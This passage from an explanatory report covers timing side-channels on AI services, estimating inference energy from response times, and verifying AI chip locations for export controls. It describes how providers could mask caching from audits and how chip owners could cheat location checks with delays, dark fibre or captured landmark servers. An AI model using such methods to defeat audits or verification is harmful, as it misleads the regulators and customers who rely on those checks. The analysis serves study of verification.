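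A provider could also remove the signal on purpose. Carlini and Nasr suggest sending tokens at a fixed rate, which would hide the effect of speculative decoding. They calculate that sending one token every 80 milliseconds would delay each token by only 4 to 13 milliseconds on average. The paper behind Microsoft's post, also called *Whisper Leak* (2025), instead proposes adding dummy packets at random moments, because a fixed rate slows delivery. Dummy packets would confuse an eavesdropper, but a customer's software could ignore them.

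*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) describes a defence that would defeat a cache audit. When someone tries many different continuations of a sensitive prompt, the system keeps using the cache but delays the answer to match the timing of a cache miss. That timing varies with load, so the system has to track it. It also delays every later token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would release the others in a burst that reveals the delay. The defence is a research prototype, but a commercial provider could build something similar. A timing test would then find no cache, even though the provider was still using one to save computation.

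## Estimating energy use from response time

A customer can time a request but can't measure the provider's electricity use. Since energy is power multiplied by time, several researchers have tried to estimate the energy from the response time. They have to assume how much power the provider's machines draw and what share each request uses.

On a single known machine, response time is an excellent guide to energy use. Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Sustainable NLP*, ran Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on one NVIDIA chip and found a correlation of 0.996 between response time and energy per request. The difficulty of the task hardly mattered. When prompts and answers were the same length, summarising a news article and copying out its first three sentences used the same energy to within 1.3% on all five models they compared. They warn that response time is a much weaker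 guide for a remote service, where it also depends on network delays, other users and batching.

### From seconds to watt-hours

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated the energy per request of 30 commercial models from their published speeds. Their formula amounts to:

energy (Wh) = (answer tokens ÷ tokens per second + time to first token) ÷ 3,600 × power per request × PUE

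PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data centre's total energy use divided by that of its computers, so it adds the cost of cooling and other overheads. The power per request, in watts, is:

power per request = share of machine used × (GPU rating × GPU load + rating of other parts × their load) ÷ batch size

The table shows where each input comes from, with the values for GPT-4o.

| Input | Source | Value for GPT-4o |
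|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, time to first token | Observed | Varies between tests |
| Length of answer | Chosen by the researchers | 300, 1,000 or 1,500 tokens |
| Type of machine | Assumed from reports of chip purchases | Eight H100s or H200s |
| Maximum power of that machine | Published | 10.2 kilowatts |
| Share of the machine used | Assumed from a guess at the model's size | All eight GPUs |
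| GPU load | Assumed from studies of other systems | 45–60% |
| Load on other parts | Assumed | 50% |
| Batch size | Assumed | 8 |
| PUE | Published average for Microsoft's cloud | 1.12 |

Eight H100s at 700 watts each account for 5.6 of the machine's 10.2 kilowatts. In the middle of the assumed load range, the whole machine draws about 5.2 kilowatts. Dividing this among the eight requests gives about 650 watts each, or 730 with overheads. A two-second response then uses about 0.41 watt-hours, close to the mean of 0.42 that Jegham and colleagues report for a 300-token answer from GPT-4o. Of the inputs to this calculation, only the response time was observed on GPT-4o itself.

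Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, and the method assigns them the same hardware. Yet for a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,500-token answer, the estimates are 11.6 and 1.6 watt-hours, respectively. The sevenfold gap must come from the difference in speed. A slow service may be running on inefficient machines, but it may also be sharing efficient ones among more users, in which case each request could use less energy than on the fast service.

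Jegham and colleagues also based some of their assumptions on speed. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, was 60% slower than GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service and 27% slower on Microsoft's. They expected a smaller model on the same chips to be at least as fast, so they concluded that OpenAI ran the mini version on older A100s. Their supporting statistical test compared energy figures that they had calculated from the timings, so it could confirm only that the two services ran at different speeds. On long prompts, they estimated 2.1 watt-hours for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for GPT-4o. If the mini version was slow because OpenAI put more users on each machine, it may well have used less energy than GPT-4o.

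### Mistral models on local machines and through the API

One way to check such estimates is to run the same model locally with a power meter. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026), in *This Is Taking Too Long*, did this with two models that Mistral offers both for download and through its paid API. They ran a set of 100 prompts ten times through the API and ten times on each of six NVIDIA chips. The table gives some of their results for Mistral-7B. The times per token are the average running time divided by the number of tokens.

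| Setup | Time for 100 prompts | Tokens | Time per token | Measured energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's API, free version | 718 s | 111,272 | 6.5 ms | – |
| H200 | 1,559 s | 327,674 | 4.8 ms | 1.04 mWh |
| H100, PCIe version | 1,820 s | 327,674 | 5.6 ms | 0.90 mWh |
| A100, 80 GB | 2,308 s | 286,219 | 8.1 ms | 1.10 mWh |

The API finished the prompts in less than half the time the H200 took, but it generated only a third as much text and was about 35% slower per token. Multiplying both total times by the same power would give an energy estimate for the API less than half that for the H200, mostly because the API's answers were shorter.

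Time per token has its own problem here, because the local machines worked on eight prompts at once. The H200's 4.8 milliseconds is an average over all the text it produced, so each of the eight answers gained a token only about every 38 milliseconds. If Krupp and colleagues sent their API requests one at a time, the API's 6.5 milliseconds is the wait between tokens of a single answer, and the API was almost six times as fast for each user. In that case the two figures measure different things, and their closeness is weak evidence about the chips behind the API.

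Krupp and colleagues chose the PCIe version of the H100, a plug-in card with a lower power rating, as a good stand-in for Mistral's hardware. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-NeMo, the card took 7.1 milliseconds per token and Mistral's API took between 6.6 and 7.3. The match was less close for Mistral-7B, where the API was 16% slower than the card. The researchers concluded that time per token can indicate the type of GPU behind an API, but they say they have no direct evidence of what Mistral uses.

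The API used an estimated 101 watt-hours to answer the 100 prompts with Mistral-7B. This figure is the API's token count multiplied by the card's measured energy per token, so the API's response time was used only to pick the card. Multiplying the card's average power by the API's 718 seconds gives 117 watt-hours. A third estimate, based on 90% of the card's rated power instead of its measured power, gave 62 watt-hours. Even with the model known and the same card assumed, the estimates differ by almost a factor of two.

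Across the six chips tested, the time per token for Mistral-7B ranged from 4.8 to 8.8 milliseconds, but the measured energy per token ranged only from 0.90 to 1.10 milliwatt-hours, because the slower chips also drew less power. Assuming the wrong chip would therefore have affected an energy estimate less than the difference in speed suggests. All six chips ran batches of eight, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of batch size.

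### A workload equivalent

In *The Real Cost of Context*, Krupp and colleagues varied the batch size and compared how response time grows with the length of the prompt and the answer. They ran Mistral-Small-2603, the mixture of experts described earlier, on two H200s, four H200s and four H100s. With batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on each machine, this made 15 local setups. The prompts had 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and the answers 500 to 2,000. For each setup they fitted the formula:

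time = β₀ + β₁I + β₂I² + β₃O + β₄IO

I is the number of tokens in the prompt and O the number in the answer. The last term is there because each new token takes longer when the KV cache is large. A second formula of the same form was fitted to the energy used by the GPUs.

They could fit only response time for the API, after subtracting a network delay measured by pinging the server every second. They then looked for the local setup whose times were closest to the API's over the whole range of lengths. They call this setup the API's workload equivalent, and they used its energy formula to estimate the API's energy use.

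The closest match was two H200s at batch size 1, with a typical gap of 1.9 seconds. The next closest was four H100s at batch size 1, with a gap of 3.4 seconds. The table applies the fitted formulas to a prompt of 100,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens.

| Part of the formula | API time | Local time | Local GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (β₀) | 0.09 s | 0.31 s | 0.08 Wh |
| Prompt, in proportion to length (β₁) | 1.81 s | 0.74 s | 0.35 Wh |
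| Prompt, with the square of length (β₂) | 2.70 s | 2.65 s | 1.00 Wh |
| Answer (β₃) | 6.71 s | 3.94 s | 0.57 Wh |
| Extra time per answer token after a long prompt (β₄) | 1.23 s | 3.57 s | 0.86 Wh |
| Total | 12.5 s | 11.2 s | 2.8 Wh |

The total times differ by only about 11%, but this is partly a coincidence of the prompt length. The API has a base time of 6.71 milliseconds per output token, compared with 3.94 for the local machine, but the local machine slows down three times as much as the API when the prompt gets longer. These differences nearly cancel at 100,000 tokens, whereas with a 10,000-token prompt the API takes 6.8 milliseconds per output token and the local machine takes 4.3. A faster or slower chip would shift all parts of the response time in roughly the same direction, so Mistral's serving stack probably differs from the local one in more than speed.

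Neither machine is near its hardware limit. Two H200s can together read 9.6 terabytes a second, and the model's 6 billion active parameters take up 12 gigabytes at the 16 bits used locally, so memory bandwidth sets a minimum of about 1.25 milliseconds per token. The local setup takes three times as long, and the API takes more than five times as long. The API's speed could therefore have many other explanations, including faster machines that serve many users at once.

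Dividing the energy column by the time for each stage shows that the two H200s draw about 1,430 watts while reading the prompt (prefill), roughly their full rating, but only about 680 watts while writing the answer (decode). Prefill uses about twice as much energy per second as decode. A formula that uses a single figure for power, like that of Jegham and colleagues, would therefore underestimate the energy used by long prompts with short answers relative to short prompts with long answers.

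### Why the match is at batch size 1

A commercial provider is unlikely to give each user two H200s. At Erdil's assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, a pair producing one token every 6.71 milliseconds for a single user would cost about $11 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $10 per million for GPT-4o in late 2024, even though GPT-4o was probably a much larger model.

The way Krupp and colleagues measured time may also have favoured small batches. At every batch size, four H200s matched the API less well than two did. This suggests that the local times with two H200s were already shorter than the API's, even in batches of 16, since extra chips should otherwise have brought them closer. But a user whose prompt is one of 16 should wait much longer than a user with the machine to themselves. By the fitted formula, two H200s need 3.4 seconds to process one 100,000-token prompt, so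 16 such prompts would take about 54 seconds before most of the writing could begin. The local figures are probably each request's share of the batch's running time, while the API figures are a user's whole wait. If so, every large batch looks too fast, and the comparison favours batch size 1 whatever batch size Mistral uses.

A larger batch would lower the energy estimate, though by less than for a short chat. In the example, prefill uses 1.3 of the 2.8 watt-hours, and batching would save little of that because prefill already keeps the chips fully busy. Decode uses another 1.4 watt-hours, most of which batching could save. On the same two chips, the request might therefore use between about 1.4 and 2.8 watt-hours of GPU energy.

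The researchers describe the result as an estimate that assumes the local machine's power characteristics, not a measurement of Mistral's consumption. They metered only the GPUs. CPUs, ordinary memory, idle machines and cooling would add to the total.

### How batching changes the energy

Batching can lengthen response time while reducing the energy used per request. In a test by Agarwal and colleagues, batches of 64 raised an A100's output fourteenfold but made each request take four times as long. Even if the chip drew twice as much power with the full batch, each request would have used only a seventh of the energy. An outsider who knew the chip but not the batch size would infer from the longer wait that the energy had risen fourfold.

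Poddar and colleagues measured the effect directly by running 4-bit versions of ten small models on a chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. Energy per request fell as the batch grew. At the same batch size, the 4-bit versions used up to twice as much energy as the 16-bit originals, because their software had to convert the numbers back to 16 bits for every calculation. But the 4-bit versions take up less memory, so more requests fit on the chip. In batches of 256, they used about a third of the energy per request that the originals used in batches of 64. The saving must come from the larger batches, since the conversion only added work. The exact size of the effect is less certain, because some combinations of model and task ran out of memory at large batch sizes, which may have made the averages for those sizes look better.

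Larger models show a similar spread. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of published measurements for Llama 3.1 70B in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. One implies about 1.7 watt-hours per prompt and the other about 0.28. They attribute the sixfold gap to differences in assumptions and in the equipment counted. Batching is one likely cause. Of the benchmarks they review, AI Energy Score runs one request at a time, while ML.ENERGY imitates the batching of a busy service.

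Jegham and colleagues also calculated, without testing it experimentally, how batch size would change their energy estimate for GPT-4o. Going from 4 requests per batch to 8 lowered the energy per request by about 45%, and going from 8 to 16 lowered it by another 43%. Their estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for a short request assumes a batch of 8, so it would be roughly 0.76 with a batch of 4 and 0.24 with a batch of 16. They chose 8 because most services return the first token within a second, which is consistent with batches of 4 to 16 in other studies. A service with faster chips, or one that does prefill on separate machines, could answer as quickly with far larger batches.

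### The providers' own figures

Google has published the most detailed account of a commercial service's energy use, and it doesn't rely on response times. Elsworth and colleagues, who work there, recorded the power drawn by the machines that run the Gemini assistant, including the smaller models that classify and route prompts. They added up the energy over a day or more and divided it by the number of prompts. For May 2025 they report 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt:

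| Component | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for demand | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh |

The figure leaves out training, the users' own devices and the networks outside Google. When the researchers counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 watt-hours per prompt. This narrower count was meant to resemble a typical laboratory benchmark, which keeps one machine busy. Across all data centres, the chips alone used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, so differences in how well Google used its machines probably changed the energy by around 40%.

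If Mistral's overheads were in the same proportion as Google's, the 2.8 watt-hours of GPU energy in the example above would become about 4.9.

Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is one model's average. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranked the models by that average, and used the average of the model that served the middle prompt. If Google moved ordinary prompts to a smaller model, the published figure could fall sharply even if no model had become more efficient. Google reports that the figure fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and 1.4 to better use of its machines. The paper doesn't give the length of the typical prompt or answer, so an outsider can't reproduce the figure by timing similar requests.

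OpenAI has given much less detail. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours but, as Elsworth and colleagues point out, he didn't explain how OpenAI had measured this or which equipment it included. Mistral's figures would be the obvious way to check the two Krupp studies, but the company published carbon emissions and water use for a 400-token answer, not energy use. An outsider can't convert those into watt-hours without knowing the source of the electricity and what else the totals cover. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the three companies' figures are hard to compare because they cover different workloads and equipment and use different units.

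Disclosure had improved little by 2026. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint*, a consumer guide, found per-query energy figures only from OpenAI and Google, and none for Microsoft's Copilot or from Anthropic, Perplexity or xAI. Company-wide reporting also has gaps. Meta is the only big technology company that discloses the water used to generate its electricity, according to Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026).

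For ordinary chat requests, outside estimates come out close to the companies' numbers:

| Estimate | Energy per request | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | Metered by the provider |
| OpenAI, average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Stated without a method |
| Epoch AI (2025), typical ChatGPT prompt | 0.3 Wh | Calculated from an assumed model size and chip |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o, 300-token answer | 0.42 Wh | Response time and assumed hardware |
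| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o, 1,000-token answer | 1.21 Wh | Response time and assumed hardware |

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, reached a similar figure by calculating how many tokens a whole machine produces under realistic load and dividing its power by that, rather than timing one user's wait. For models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100s, they estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, with the middle half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60. They work for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and they argue that widely cited estimates are 4 to 20 times too high because they don't reflect how large providers run their machines. Epoch AI has since put a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 watt-hours, but that figure includes a share of the energy spent on developing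 the model.

The agreement supports the order of magnitude of estimates based on response time, but it is a weak test of them. Altman's average covers requests of unknown length to an unstated mix of models, and choosing a batch size between 4 and 16 can put the GPT-4o estimate above or below his figure. Google's figure has a documented method, but Jegham and colleagues didn't time Gemini.

For long requests, the estimates are much further apart. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long prompt to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, uses 39 watt-hours. Oviedo and colleagues' median for queries fifteen times the usual length is 3.9 watt-hours. The models and requests differ, but the tenfold gap is far larger than any in the table, and neither OpenAI's average nor Google's median helps resolve the disagreement.

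## Finding the physical location of AI hardware

Response time is firmer evidence of a machine's distance than of its energy use, because no signal can travel faster than light. A machine that replies quickly must be nearby, regardless of which model it runs or how much power it draws.

### The speed-of-light limit

Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in the glass of an optical fibre, which carries most long-distance internet traffic. The signal has to reach the machine and come back, so:

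maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A machine that replies after 6 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. If the tester is in Paris, the machine could be in London but not in Madrid. It is probably closer than 600 kilometres, because switches, indirect cable routes and the machine's processing take up some of the 6 milliseconds.

A fast reply rules out distant locations because an operator can't make it arrive sooner than the cable allows. But operators can delay a reply for as long as they like, so a slow one proves very little. If a reply takes 60 milliseconds, the machine could be anywhere from the next building to 6,000 kilometres away.

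Ordinary internet traffic often travels far below the speed limit. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 kilometres instead of the direct 7,500. Round trips from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. Converting these delays into distances would put the two cities about equally far from Seoul.

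Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre because light travels faster through air and space than through glass. A cautious tester can allow for them by assuming signals travel at 300 kilometres per millisecond, which extends the 6-millisecond limit to 900 kilometres. But many machines that are where they are claimed to be then fail the check. Based on some experiments with real delays, IAPS thinks this could happen in more than half of cases.

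### Why a chatbot's response time doesn't locate its chips

A reply that takes over 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. Chatbots usually take longer than that to produce a first token. In Epoch AI's tests, GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds with a 50,000-token prompt. A delay of 1.3 seconds only limits the distance to 130,000 kilometres, which is more than three times the Earth's circumference.

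Subtracting the computing time would help only if the tester knew it to within a few milliseconds. Even after Epoch AI had reduced the variation in Claude Sonnet 5's response times, the median deviation at 250,000 tokens was 0.11 seconds, which corresponds to a distance of 11,000 kilometres. A tester could cancel out the computing time by sending the same prompts from several cities and comparing the average waits, but only if one data centre answered them all. A provider may send requests from different cities to different data centres, or move them between regions when one is busy.

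Pinging the service, or sending it a tiny message that needs no computing, avoids the long wait for the model's answer. But the reply often comes from a front-end server near the user. A 5-millisecond ping shows only that this server is within 500 kilometres, and the server may relay the prompt to chips on another continent.

Relaying a message through more servers can't make a newly computed answer arrive sooner, because every extra leg adds time. If a small model takes no more than 30 milliseconds to answer a question that nobody could have predicted, its chips are within 3,000 kilometres of the person asking. Large chatbots almost never answer that fast.

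### Timing a reply from a particular chip

The method works much better when the chip itself responds and has almost nothing to compute. Interest in locating chips this way comes mainly from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by buying chips in a third country and shipping them to China.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a check that uses landmark servers, which are trusted machines in known places. With a few details filled in, it runs as follows:

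1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, such as a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server verifies the signature and records how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance, which draws a circle on the map. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

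The signature is a form of attestation, a cryptographic proof of the chip's identity. Without it, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the challenges while the chip ran in China. The random number prevents the smuggler from recording valid replies in advance. With both safeguards, the computer in Malaysia can only forward each challenge to China and wait for the chip to sign it, which delays the reply by the time of the round trip. *AI compute governance*, a blog post on the method, estimates that signing itself takes under a millisecond, which would loosen the distance limit by less than 100 kilometres.

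An export regulator only needs to show that a chip is closer to a landmark than the nearest forbidden territory is. IAPS gives an example using measured delays between data centres. A message between Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip with that delay is within 933 kilometres of Osaka and can't be in China. If the buyer had secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers much of China but also Tokyo, so the slow reply gives the regulator a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling.

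The Tokyo chip passes by a small margin. The nearest corner of China is roughly 960 kilometres from Osaka, so another 0.3 milliseconds on the round trip would have made China a possible location. If the calculation assumed that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the circle would have a radius of 1,400 kilometres and reach Shanghai.

Verifying a chip's location is even harder in South Korea. According to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a landmark in Seoul is 390 kilometres from China across the Yellow Sea and 38 kilometres from North Korea. A chip would have to reply within 3.9 milliseconds to rule out China and within 0.38 milliseconds to rule out North Korea. Yet a round trip between Microsoft's two South Korean data-centre regions typically took 10 milliseconds, so a legal chip in one region would fail a check run from the other. Near a sensitive border,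 the landmark has to be in the same city as the chip, or perhaps even the same building.

The post suggests a way to reduce false alarms from busy networks. Along with the signed challenge, the server sends an ordinary ping to the chip's reported internet address. Congestion should slow both, so an unusually large difference between their response times would suggest that a machine at that address is forwarding the challenge to a chip farther away. But whoever controls the address can delay the ping too. Pinging other machines nearby might expose the delay.

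### What the trials measured

Researchers have tried a simple version of the attested check on NVIDIA's H100. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the prototype as rudimentary and successful, but gives no figure for its accuracy.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives figures for rented chips that offered the customer no attestation. The first test timed messages between a machine said to be in Sofia and 30 public landmarks. The tightest limit these timings placed on the machine's location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 kilometres, which ruled out nine other sites, from New York to Sydney, but not Reykjavik.

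The researchers did much better with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of volunteers' measuring devices. For a machine with a B200, a recent NVIDIA chip, 169 devices returned times. The researchers discarded one device whose time, under a millisecond, was too short for its registered position, which was presumably wrong. The nearest of the rest measured 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres. Together, the devices placed it within 44 kilometres of the data centre that the provider had named. The result for an older V100 chip was less accurate because the devices were farther away, not because of the chip. The nearest useful device gave a limit of 298 kilometres, and the result was within 270 kilometres of the named site.

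These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers checked their measurements against the provider's own claim because they had no independent record of where the machines were. In both tests the method rejected all 11 decoy sites, but ruling out Sydney for a machine in Europe is far easier than telling which side of a border it is on. For the B200, the timed replies came from an open port on the host computer. The researchers identified the chip separately, by a pattern in its memory delays, and stored both results in one certificate. They argue that this defeats relays, but the timing alone doesn't show that the chip was in the same place as the host.

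Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, also want to identify chips by their physical quirks. They worry that someone who has a chip and good laboratory equipment might extract its private key and use it in a decoy. Their program instead makes the chip's many processing units race to update a shared counter. Small manufacturing differences affect the order of the updates, which serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge sets different starting delays, so a smuggler can't reuse an old answer.

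In 480 runs on 24 H200 chips, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better of two runs identified it every time. Tee and Happel didn't test whether the method could locate a chip, and its slow speed is a serious obstacle because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. A smuggler who found a way to finish a run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide 2,900 kilometres of distance. The researchers recognise this problem and say that the fingerprints also need tests on more chips, at different temperatures and over longer periods.

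### How an owner could cheat

Adding delay is the easiest form of cheating, and it can fool a system that estimates a position from typical delays. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such attacks moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. A regulator can defend against this by setting a time limit and counting every late reply as a failure, so that adding delay can only make the owner fail the check.

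An owner can also remove avoidable delay by renting dark fibre, unused cable that gives a message a direct route with no other traffic. IAPS considers a chip in Kaliningrad, in Russia, whose owner wants it to seem to be in Gdansk, in Poland. Renting a strand between the two cities might cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Even so, a round trip along some 125 kilometres of cable takes at least 1.25 milliseconds. A landmark in Gdansk would expose the false location if it required a reply within 1 millisecond, but not if it allowed 3 milliseconds to avoid flagging honest users.

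An attacker who takes over the landmarks can report any response time, so the limit on signal speed no longer constrains the attack. In one study that IAPS describes, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the estimated location by about 700 kilometres. Takeover is a particular risk for landmark servers inside the country that the regulator suspects.

The check also requires the chip to be running and connected, so, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, it can't follow a chip through shipping or storage. They would use it for continuous monitoring and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number labels. A dummy server can't sign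 a challenge, so an attested check would have been harder to fool in that way.

### From optional software to a likely legal requirement

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had developed optional software for customers that could estimate where its chips were. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, the software combined readings from the chip with communication times to NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA confirmed that it was building a monitoring service but not that the service could locate chips. TechInformed reported that the location feature would come first to the newer Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation, and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. That may be accurate enough to identify the country a chip is in, but perhaps not near a border.

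The software became a product called Fleet Intelligence, and NVIDIA gradually required more cloud companies to use it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. By then it covered more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Diario Libre's *Nvidia refuerza el control sobre la ubicación de sus chips* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA announced no penalties for companies that refuse.

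Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. That version called for location verification by whatever techniques are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect, so it didn't prescribe timed replies. It would also make chipmakers report credible signs that their products had reached forbidden users, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

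The Senate then put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but not endorsed it. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include it in the final bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Act was therefore likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill. Eastland writes that the Act would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so chipmakers might be able to comply without timing anything.

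Supporters of timed checks argue that chip smuggling is widespread and that the agency responsible for stopping it, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is small. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. The Bureau can't inspect every data centre that buys such chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that timed checks would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. An earlier IAPS estimate was lower, at less than $1 million for the whole system over several years, using a few dozen servers. Both estimates come from people who favour the idea, but even the higher one is small compared with the value of the smuggled chips. IAPS also argues that better tracking could reduce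 the need for blanket bans on sales to whole countries.

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study first. Others objected that the bill allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. According to Transformer, researchers who support the method reply that the chips already contain the necessary key and need only new software, which might take as little as six months. NVIDIA's own tracking software has since weakened the claim that this can't be done, though it is a tool for cooperative customers and hasn't had to withstand a determined smuggler.

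The objection about trust is harder to answer with engineering. Foreign buyers may not want chips that report to an American company or government, and could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer points out that timed checks need neither a back door nor a "kill switch", and that the bill requires neither. But IAPS suggests that regulators could one day disable or slow down chips that fail a check, so buyers have some reason to worry about what might follow location tracking.

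Location checks would also miss a common way around the controls. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries over the internet, and those chips would pass the checks because they are where they should be. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, addresses this, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

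An observer with no access to the chips at a known site can estimate how many the site could hold by looking at its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. The cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it.

The observer can estimate how much equipment a site can run by counting the cooling units and multiplying by the heat each can remove. That figure comes from the manufacturer's rating if the model is recognisable, or from the size of the fans if it isn't. If a site has 50 units that can each remove 2.5 megawatts, and a fifth are spares, it can run about 100 megawatts of equipment. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large AI data centres this way, combining satellite images with permits and company statements.

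Electricity records provide a check on the count. Planning documents may give the size of the grid connection, and permits for backup generators often list their output. These figures show how much power the site could use, which may exceed its actual use because developers often secure more than they need at first. Thermal satellite images can show whether the cooling equipment was running when they were taken, though weather and the type of cooling affect how warm it looks.

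Converting power into chips requires one more assumption:

number of GPUs = site power ÷ power per GPU, including overheads

Jegham and colleagues' figures for a machine with eight H100s come to 1.275 kilowatts per GPU, or about 1.4 with cooling and other overheads. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site could support about 71,000 GPUs (100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW). The 100,000 GPUs that NVIDIA's tracking software covered would need about 140 megawatts, which a single large site could supply.

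The result changes considerably if an assumption is wrong:

| Assumption | GPUs |
|---|---|
| 100 MW for the whole site, 1.4 kW per GPU | 71,000 |
| 100 MW for the computers alone, 1.275 kW per GPU | 78,000 |
| True site power 30% lower, at 70 MW | 50,000 |
| True site power 30% higher, at 130 MW | 93,000 |
| Newer chips that need 2 kW each | 50,000 |
| Only half the building filled | 36,000 |

The site with fewer GPUs, 50,000, could be the more powerful one, because chips that need 2 kilowatts each are probably newer and do more work per watt. Knowing the type of chip therefore matters as much as counting the cooling units, but satellite images don't show what is inside the building.

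They also cannot show what the chips are doing. The same 71,000 GPUs could be training one large model, answering questions with a dozen smaller ones, or working for outside customers. A contract or company announcement may reveal who rents the site, but rarely which model runs there.

Detailed power readings might at least help distinguish training from use. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the power draw of the whole site can rise and fall within seconds. Users send their requests independently, so the swings between prefill and decode should average out across thousands of requests, leaving a slower rise and fall that follows the users' day.

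Several ordinary practices would blur this difference. Operators can smooth a training run's power swings with batteries or by giving idle chips filler work. Providers can flatten the daily pattern of a public service by running non-urgent jobs on quiet nights. Some training consists largely of the model writing answers that are then scored, so its power draw could look much like that of a public service. The observer would also need readings from the site's grid connection every second or so, and only the operator or the electricity company is likely to have those.

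## Odd figures and what explained them

Sometimes a system is slower, worse or busier than it should be, and people have to guess why. In the five cases below, someone later produced evidence of the cause, so the first guesses can be checked against it. The first case doesn't involve AI, but it shows how much someone can learn from odd resource use on a machine they control.

### Processor time and the xz backdoor

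In March 2024 Andres Freund, who was testing the PostgreSQL database, discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used data-compression package for Linux. According to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, the backdoor would have let an attacker run any code on an affected machine through the software that handles remote logins. It had already reached openSUSE Tumbleweed and the testing versions of some other Linux distributions.

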